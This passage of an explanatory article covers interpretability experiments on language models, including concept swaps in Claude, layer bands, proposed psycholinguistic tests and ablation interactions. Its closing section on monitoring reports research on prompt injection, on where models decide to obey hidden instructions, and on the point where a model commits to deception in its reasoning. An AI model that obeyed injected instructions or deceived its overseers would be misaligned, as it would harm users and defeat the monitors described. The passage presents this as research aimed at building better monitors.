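Here *V*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *V*, gives the amount of each direction in the vector *h*, and σ swaps the two amounts. If *h* contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new vector contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The rest of *h* stays the same. After this swap, the model answered "6" to the question about the animal that spins webs, as if it had identified an ant.

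The researchers tried the method on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

There was another possible explanation, because the direction for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8". Swapping in "ant" could then bring in a little of "6" and change the answer directly. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the depths at which the two swaps worked. If the model really takes two steps, we would expect this pattern:

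| | Before the model looks up the number of legs | After it has looked up the number |
|---|---|---|
| **Swap "spider" with "ant"** | Answer changes to 6 | Answer stays 8 |
| **Swap "8" with "6"** | Answer stays 8, because neither number is active yet | Answer changes to 6 |

In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier than the answer swap, measured by the median. If the "spider" swap worked only by bringing in part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. This difference is better evidence for ordered steps than the lens rankings, because it shows that the output depended on the two concepts at different depths.

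Nanda considered the alternative that the model doesn't reason in steps. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", it might get a general "Frenchness" from "champagne" and combine it with "capital city" to produce "Paris". It could do this in parallel, without first identifying France. Swapping France and swapping Paris should then be about equally effective. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude because the two swaps work at different depths.

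The results were less clear when Nanda and two co-workers repeated the experiments on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. For some prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer. But across their full set of two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. The arithmetic result didn't replicate either, possibly because of their own errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. The best evidence for ordered steps therefore still comes from Claude.

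Even in Claude, swaps work much better for some concepts than for others. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap of France for China to several questions, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words in none of 48. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or that its directions for numbers don't match the ones the lens finds. Either possibility casts doubt on the arithmetic example, which relies on the lens reading numbers correctly, and makes the patching results more important there.

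### The proposed bands and ambiguous inputs

Gurnee and colleagues also propose that the network as a whole has three bands:

| Band | Approximate layers | What the lens shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** ("sensory") | Below 38 | Mostly noise |
| **Middle** ("workspace") | 38 to 92 | Concepts that often persist from one token to the next |
| **Output** ("motor") | Above 92 | The next token |

The boundaries also appear when the researchers compare the geometry of the lens directions across layers. But some models change more gradually, and Gurnee and colleagues say that sampling the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. In Qwen, Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands, two or three of them within the supposed workspace. The early band is the least certain, since the lens might miss concepts that are already there.

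Gurnee and colleagues ran a test that didn't rely on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ...", they replaced the country's starting vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, (1 − α)*e*ᴮ + α*e*ᴬ. They raised α from 0 to 1 and measured how close the vector at each layer was to the one each country produced alone. In the early layers, the vector changed smoothly with α. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country's vector until α passed a threshold, then switched to the other's.

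An even average could hide individual runs that each favour one country, so the researchers also examined individual runs with the most balanced mixtures. In early layers, most runs fell between the two countries. By the middle of the workspace band, most were close to one or the other. These results favour commitment to one interpretation over a blend of both, a distinction that averaged reading times rarely reveal.

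This doesn't show that the model makes a decision at layer 38. The range of mixtures that gave an intermediate result narrowed steeply between layers 21 and 42, so the change was spread over about a fifth of the network. The inputs were also artificial, since a vector halfway between two countries doesn't correspond to any word, and a network may move it towards a familiar one. With a garden-path sentence, keeping both readings available is useful, and Pythia's features for both were active together.

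In a preliminary observation of more natural ambiguity, Nanda and his co-workers saw that the lens on Qwen often showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" or "this sentence" when the type of text was unclear. After a line about a drummer boy that ended in an unexpected line break, these tokens appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". Adding clarifying context made them less common, and the type of text then appeared earlier.

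This looks a little like a process that detects an ambiguity and then resolves it. Subtracting the directions for these tokens also made Qwen less likely to recognise puns or continue a rhyme. But removing the directions altogether had little effect, and the tokens also appeared after gibberish, so they may only signal confusion. One test sentence, "Time flies like an arrow; Fruit flies like a banana", depends on grammar, but most of the examples concerned wordplay or genre, so they provide little evidence about how the model parses a sentence.

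An experiment on naming countries gives better evidence that depth matters. The researchers gave the model 63 sentences that hinted at a concept, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have named a different country. Removing "France" from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say it in either case. So the same concept contributes to different tasks at different depths, which a probe for "France" would not reveal.

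### Broadcasting without feedback

The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which proposes that specialised brain systems share selected information by broadcasting it to one another. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of something similar in Claude. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a small set of attention heads carried them between positions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that these directions have far more components reading from and writing to them than ordinary directions do, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

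In a transformer, this broadcast can travel only to higher layers and, through attention, to later positions. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, regard this as a key difference from the brain. Their paper *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) explains that loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, and that the circuits that first extracted a piece of information become more active once it enters. A single transformer pass lacks this feedback.

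They also suggest two ways a transformer might partly make up for this. One is depth, which could play some of the role that time plays in the brain, because successive layers can carry out serial steps. The other is generated text. The arithmetic result makes the comparison between depth and time more plausible, since Opus seems to build on one result several layers later. But the lower layers still can't use that result for later words unless a researcher supplies it by back-patching.

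### Order in reasoning and order in parsing

A model can carry out reasoning steps in order without processing grammar before meaning. Identifying "the animal that spins webs" requires both the meaning of "spins webs" and the grammatical information that the animal does the spinning. The spider experiments begin after the model has combined the two, so they can't show which it used first.

Grammar also seems to depend very little on the concepts the lens detects. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. The heaviest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely changed performance on a test of grammatical acceptability. In another experiment, a past-tense sentence strongly affected a probe for tense, although "past" stayed far down the lens's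 ranking. The model evidently represents and uses grammatical information without this kind of lens direction, so parsing need not share the workspace's boundaries.

The same was true of some other information, such as the language of a passage. When the model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish after the swap, even though the lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks. Information can therefore take different routes depending on the task, and a stage that is necessary for one answer may be irrelevant to another.

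Even within arithmetic, doing the steps in order doesn't tie each operation to a fixed layer. Addition has to come first in "(4 + 17) × 2" but second in "4 × 17 + 2". A network with one band of layers for addition and a higher one for multiplication would have trouble with the second problem. To solve both, a network needs either components at several depths that can do the same operation or a method that skips some of the steps.

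Back-patching suggests that this flexibility has limits. If a model can use a fact when the intermediate result arrives at a lower layer, but not at the layer where it first appears, then the components that retrieve that fact probably work in only some of the network's layers. That would constrain where the model can perform a step, though the order of the steps still depends on the question.

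## Tests for a claim about where a decision is made

Psycholinguists tested staged models by changing one cue in a sentence and checking when reading slowed down. Researchers can use the same designs on a network, with layers in place of milliseconds and internal vectors in place of reading times. Five of these designs bear on layerwise claims:

| Test | What to change | What to measure | Counts against staging or a sudden choice | Counts against interaction or a gradual choice |
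|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched sentences** | How well a noun fits as the verb's object | The noun's grammatical role, layer by layer | Fit matters in the first layer where the role appears | Fit has no effect there, although the model already represents it |
| **Single items** | Only the sentence | One curve per sentence | Each curve rises gradually | Each curve jumps |
| **Balanced cues** | Whether the cues agree | The layer where the answer settles | Conflict delays even the first grammatical choice | Conflict delays nothing |
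| **Late reversal** | A cue after the supposed decision | The output | The output changes | The output stays the same, although the same edit works earlier |
| **Joint intervention** | Two cues, separately and together | The grammatical role and the output | The cues affect each other in the first grammatical layer | The effects add up at every layer (weak evidence) |

The single-item test gives evidence only about whether a choice is sudden. A network could combine all its cues and still make the choice within one layer.

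### A meaning cue at the first grammatical layer

A researcher could compare how strongly Pythia's object detectors respond to "bill" and to "weather" after "After the politician signed the ...". The two nouns are different words, though, so a detector might respond more to one of them in any sentence. The same nouns after "arrived", which can't take an object, give a baseline:

meaning effect = (bill − weather after "signed") − (bill − weather after "arrived")

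Suppose the object detector first appears in layer 3, with activations of 0.50 and 0.30 after "signed" and 0.15 and 0.10 after "arrived". The meaning effect is (0.50 − 0.30) − (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.15, which counts against a grammar-first step. If the effect is zero in layer 3 and appears in layer 4, that favours such a step. But the researcher also has to show that by layer 3 the model already represented weather as an unlikely thing to sign. Otherwise, the effect may be missing from layer 3 only because that information wasn't available yet.

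Both baselines have drawbacks. Hanna and Mueller found that "arrived" doesn't fully remove the models' preference for the object reading, whereas a comma after the verb makes them prefer the other reading. But the comma adds a token, and Slobodkin and colleagues showed that distance alone can change the apparent order of tasks. Running the test with both baselines would help.

The full design is a proposal, but two papers have tested whether probes for grammaticality respond to meaning. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on both plausible and implausible ones. Averaged across models, accuracy was only 1.06 percentage points lower on the implausible sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that its probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences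 better than the models' probabilities did, and that plausibility affected the probabilities more than the probe.

These results suggest that models have a grammatical signal that is largely independent of meaning, which lends some support to the staged account. But both readings of a garden-path opening are grammatical, so a grammaticality probe can't show which reading the model prefers or whether plausibility affected that preference.

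Any probe result also needs an intervention to back it up. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probes for sentence structure usually worked best in the first half of the network, but the probes' accuracy didn't predict how well a model did on tests of grammar, even for subject-verb agreement.

### One curve per sentence

Averaging over sentences can make sudden choices look gradual, much as Lewis's serial reader looks parallel when its choices are inconsistent. Suppose the average score for the correct reading of 100 sentences rises steadily from 0 at layer 10 to 1 at layer 20. Every sentence might gain 0.1 per layer, or a different ten sentences might jump from 0 to 1 at each layer. At layer 15 the average is 0.5 in both cases, but the standard deviation across sentences is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

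This is much easier to check in a network than in people, because the network gives essentially the same numbers every time it processes the same sentence. If the readout jumps at a different layer for each sentence, the model makes sudden choices but has no fixed decision layer. The researcher should repeat the measurement with a second readout, because a jump can also occur when a vector suddenly becomes readable to the first one.

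The Hard Decision Layer study reports averages for each dataset. In Qwen, most questions almost certainly changed at the same layer, but Llama's averages could result from several different patterns. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal have released their code and results, so plotting a curve for each question should be easy. Gurnee and colleagues did examine individual runs when they mixed two countries' vectors, and found that most runs favoured one country by the middle layers. The equivalent test on garden-path sentences has only been proposed.

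A rule for locating a boundary can also make a gradual change look sudden. In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) edited visual information at each layer of six models that answer questions about images. They placed a boundary where the edit's effect fell below 10% of its peak and mostly stayed there. An effect that shrank by a fifth at every layer would reach that level about 11 layers after its peak, although nothing special happens there. Zhou, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth decline would satisfy their rule.

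### Conflicting cues and late settling

The competition algorithm settled in 5 cycles when the cues agreed and in 50 when they were perfectly balanced. To look for the same pattern in a network, a researcher could vary how often a verb takes an object and how well the noun fits, then record the layer after which the leading reading never changes. An interactive account predicts that this layer will come later when the cues conflict. On a staged account, conflict with meaning can delay the final choice but not the first grammatical choice.

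That version is a proposal, but Hu and colleagues, who compared changes across layers with human response times, ran a similar test on other kinds of question. They asked 18 language models, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, questions with and without a tempting wrong answer. For example, Chicago is a tempting answer for the capital of Illinois (Springfield), but Marseilles is not very tempting for the capital of France.

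One study measured "time to decision", the layer from which the logit lens consistently favours the correct answer. It was generally later when there was a tempting wrong answer, although the difference shrank in larger models.

Part of that delay may come from the scoring. If a model never favours the correct answer, the measure records the model's last layer. Suppose a 32-layer model settles at layer 20 on every question it gets right, but gets 30% of the tempting questions and 10% of the others wrong. The averages are then 23.6 and 21.2, a difference of 2.4 layers, even though the model settles no later on the tempting questions it gets right. Comparing only correctly answered questions would avoid this.

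Even a real delay has two possible explanations. The answers might be nearly tied for many layers, or the model might first favour the wrong answer and then correct it. Hu and colleagues' other measure, how strongly a model favours the wrong answer before the end, helps to distinguish them. For questions about capitals and animal categories, tempting wrong answers generally increased this early preference, which looks like correction. For syllogisms and questions about gender stereotypes, they delayed the decision without increasing the preference, which looks more like a near tie. None of these questions involved choosing a grammatical structure.

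### Contrary cues after the decision

If an answer has settled by layer 20, a contrary cue introduced at layer 21 shouldn't change it. To test this, a researcher must find an edit that reverses the answer when applied at an early layer, then apply it at the same strength to successively later layers.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a result that favours early commitment. In the experiment, Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, completed rhyming verse. After the model had apparently chosen a rhyme, Jacopin added a feature for a different rhyme in the last three layers, at up to twice the strength of the original commitment. The output didn't change to the new rhyme, and the probability of the chosen word rose.

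Another experiment in the paper suggests that "irrevocable", Jacopin's word for this commitment, is too strong. It used a larger set of features and suppressed the natural rhyme while adding another. In the best of 264 cases, adding the new feature at the last layer gave its word a probability of 52%. Adding a contrary cue may fail on its own but succeed when support for the original answer is also removed. Jacopin also considers that later layers in any transformer may tend to preserve a strong prediction, in which case the result would not reveal a special commitment mechanism.

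The position of the edit matters too. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, Jacopin replaced the vectors at the subject of a factual sentence. Replacing them in the first four layers changed 134 of 596 predictions, and replacing them in the last four changed none. Jacopin concludes that the factual decision is irrevocable by layer 12. But attention had probably copied the relevant information to the last position by then, so the result only shows that the prediction no longer depends on the subject's vectors. A fair test would change that information wherever it is stored at the layer being tested.

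A cue can lose its influence while the answer is still changing. When Zhou and colleagues edited visual information, the effect was 14 to 26 times larger before their boundary than after it. But readouts of the models' yes-or-no answers kept developing after the boundary, so using the visual edit to locate the decision would have placed it too early. Zhou and colleagues also report that edits made after the readouts had settled could still change answers, so a stable readout doesn't show that an answer is fixed. These late edits rarely corrected mistakes, though. In one test, they corrected two errors in one model and none in three others.

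The edit must also change a cue rather than the answer itself. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, excluded layers where a probe could already read the answer letter, because editing those layers could change the output for a trivial reason. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer from models' vectors. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, with the largest effect in the late layers. The output depends on that direction, but the model could have finished processing the evidence in much earlier layers.

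### Removing two cues together

Suppose the comma's score minus the score of "was" is 2.0, and a researcher removes two cues that favour the comma, first separately and then together. The last column converts each score into the comma's probability, counting only the two tokens:

| Cues removed | Score | Loss | Probability of comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | – | 0.88 |
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
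| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Both, if the losses add | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| Both, as observed | −0.6 | 2.6 | 0.35 |

The interaction is the loss that the separate effects don't explain:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{loss}_{AB} - \text{loss}_A - \text{loss}_B = 2.6 - 0.8 - 1.0 = 0.8$$

If each cue contributed a fixed amount, removing A would lower the score by 0.8 whether or not B was present. With B already removed, it lowers the score by 1.6, from 1.0 to −0.6, so the effect of A depends on B. Each cue may partly substitute for the other, so the score falls most when both are removed.

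An interaction can also make the joint loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses. For example, if a unit is active only when a noun is inanimate *and* a verb may be a participle, removing either cue switches it off, and removing the other then causes no further loss. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 among attention heads that work in sequence. Some heads detect that a name has been repeated, and later heads use that information. In all 36 pairs of such heads, each head mattered less once the other had been removed.

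Strict sequences therefore produce interactions too, so an interaction at the output can't refute a staged account. To test such an account, the researcher has to measure the grammatical representation in the first layer where it appears. If the effect of a meaning cue there depends on a grammatical cue, grammar alone did not build that representation. Additive effects are only weak evidence against interactive processing, because the competition algorithm itself begins by adding weighted cues. This test, with one grammatical cue and one meaning cue, is a proposal. Existing studies mostly remove attention heads instead.

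Self-repair could produce the whole interaction in the table. Suppose A contributes 1.6 and B contributes 1.0 in the intact model, with no interaction between them. When A is removed, a backup that relies on B restores 0.8, so the measured loss is only 0.8. Removing both also disables the backup, so the loss is the full 2.6. Self-repair could also hide a real interaction. If a unit that needs both cues makes the joint loss 0.8 smaller than the sum of the separate losses, and the failed backup makes it 0.8 larger, the losses look additive.

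In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of effect in GPT-2. They removed three heads that help the model name the right person in sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct name's lead fell by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing those heads together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. When they removed the main heads but held the backup heads they had identified at their normal outputs, the lead dropped sharply. Freezing components this way helps separate self-repair from an interaction in the intact model.

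*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that the effects of two heads were close to additive when the researchers fixed both heads' outputs. An ordinary patch to the earlier head gives a different result because the later head recomputes its output.

The choice of scale can also create or hide an interaction. In the table, removing each cue separately lowers the comma's probability by 0.11 and 0.15, so adding those losses predicts a probability of 0.62 with both removed. If the scores were additive, the probability would be 0.55, which looks like an extra loss of 0.07. If removing both cues left a score of about 0.48 instead of 0.2, the probabilities would look additive even though the scores interacted. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before running the test and report results on both scales.

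Interactions in real models can be large enough to reverse a component's apparent role. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads thought to perform the naming task in GPT-2 lowered performance by about 4.8 points, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other heads improved performance when the 26 were present but reduced it once the 26 were removed. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured substantial interactions in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also found that patching and ablation gave clearly different effects in all five cases it examined, so one method is not a safe substitute for the other.

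### Where the comparison with readers fails

In some ways, networks are much better experimental subjects than people. A researcher can run the same sentence thousands of times without the network learning from it, and can remove a single cue halfway through processing, neither of which is possible in a reading experiment with people. But removing a cue means editing the network's vectors, and the edited vectors may be unlike any that the network normally produces, so a strange result may reveal little about ordinary processing.

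Depth is also a poor proxy for reading time, because a transformer runs all its layers however easy the word is. Hu and colleagues ask whether a run of a large model is comparable to one person's reading, since it might resemble an average over many people. If so, two interpretations active in the model could correspond to different people who each adopt only one.

Models also don't necessarily parse sentences as people do. Standard models greatly underestimate the difficulty of garden-path sentences, and matching human reading times may take special training, such as the fine-tuning Yoshida and colleagues used. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) studies how models rely less on sentence structure and more on plausibility as sentences become more complex. A network could therefore pass a test for interaction on difficult sentences and fail it on simple ones. The tests can show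 how a particular model handles particular sentences, but they can't settle how people read.

### Costs for monitoring and early stopping

Developers can monitor a model by running a probe on its vectors at one layer, but this is risky if they confuse information about a threat with the model's response to it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The attack was readable from the first layer, but only interventions in later layers changed whether the model obeyed.

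Suppose a model reads 100 documents that contain attacks and obeys the attacks in 20 of them. A perfect probe for attacks raises 100 alarms, 80 of them for attacks that the model resists. That may be what a developer wants from an attack detector, but as a measure of how often the model misbehaves, it is five times too high. To predict obedience, the developer should test probes at different layers and choose the layer whose probe best predicts what the model does on new documents.

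A probe can also read the right layer at the wrong token position. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looked for the point in models' written reasoning where they commit to deception. In one example, the likelihood of deception rose sharply at the sentence where the model moved from weighing its options to stating a plan. A probe run only at the end of the prompt would finish before the model had written that sentence.

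Early stopping saves computation by taking the answer from an intermediate layer. This works well for Qwen in the Hard Decision Layer results. Stopping at layer 25 would skip 11 of the model's 36 layers, and accuracy there was within three percentage points of final accuracy on all four datasets.

Stopping Llama at layer 18 would skip 14 of its 32 layers but lose about a fifth of its correct answers on QASC. With Roman numerals as labels, even Qwen would lose about a quarter. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that removing the last layers could seriously harm performance when the prompt format changes.

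Later layers don't always improve accuracy. On the graduate-level questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 41% at its supposed decision layer to 32% at the final layer, though with only 100 questions, some of that drop could be chance.

A more cautious system could choose a stopping layer for each question, for example once the leading answer has stayed the same for several layers. But a default answer can also stay the same for several layers before the model uses the evidence, as "was" did in the toy model after "arrived". Before relying on such a rule, a developer should check how often the remaining layers would have changed the answer, using the prompt formats and kinds of question the system will receive.
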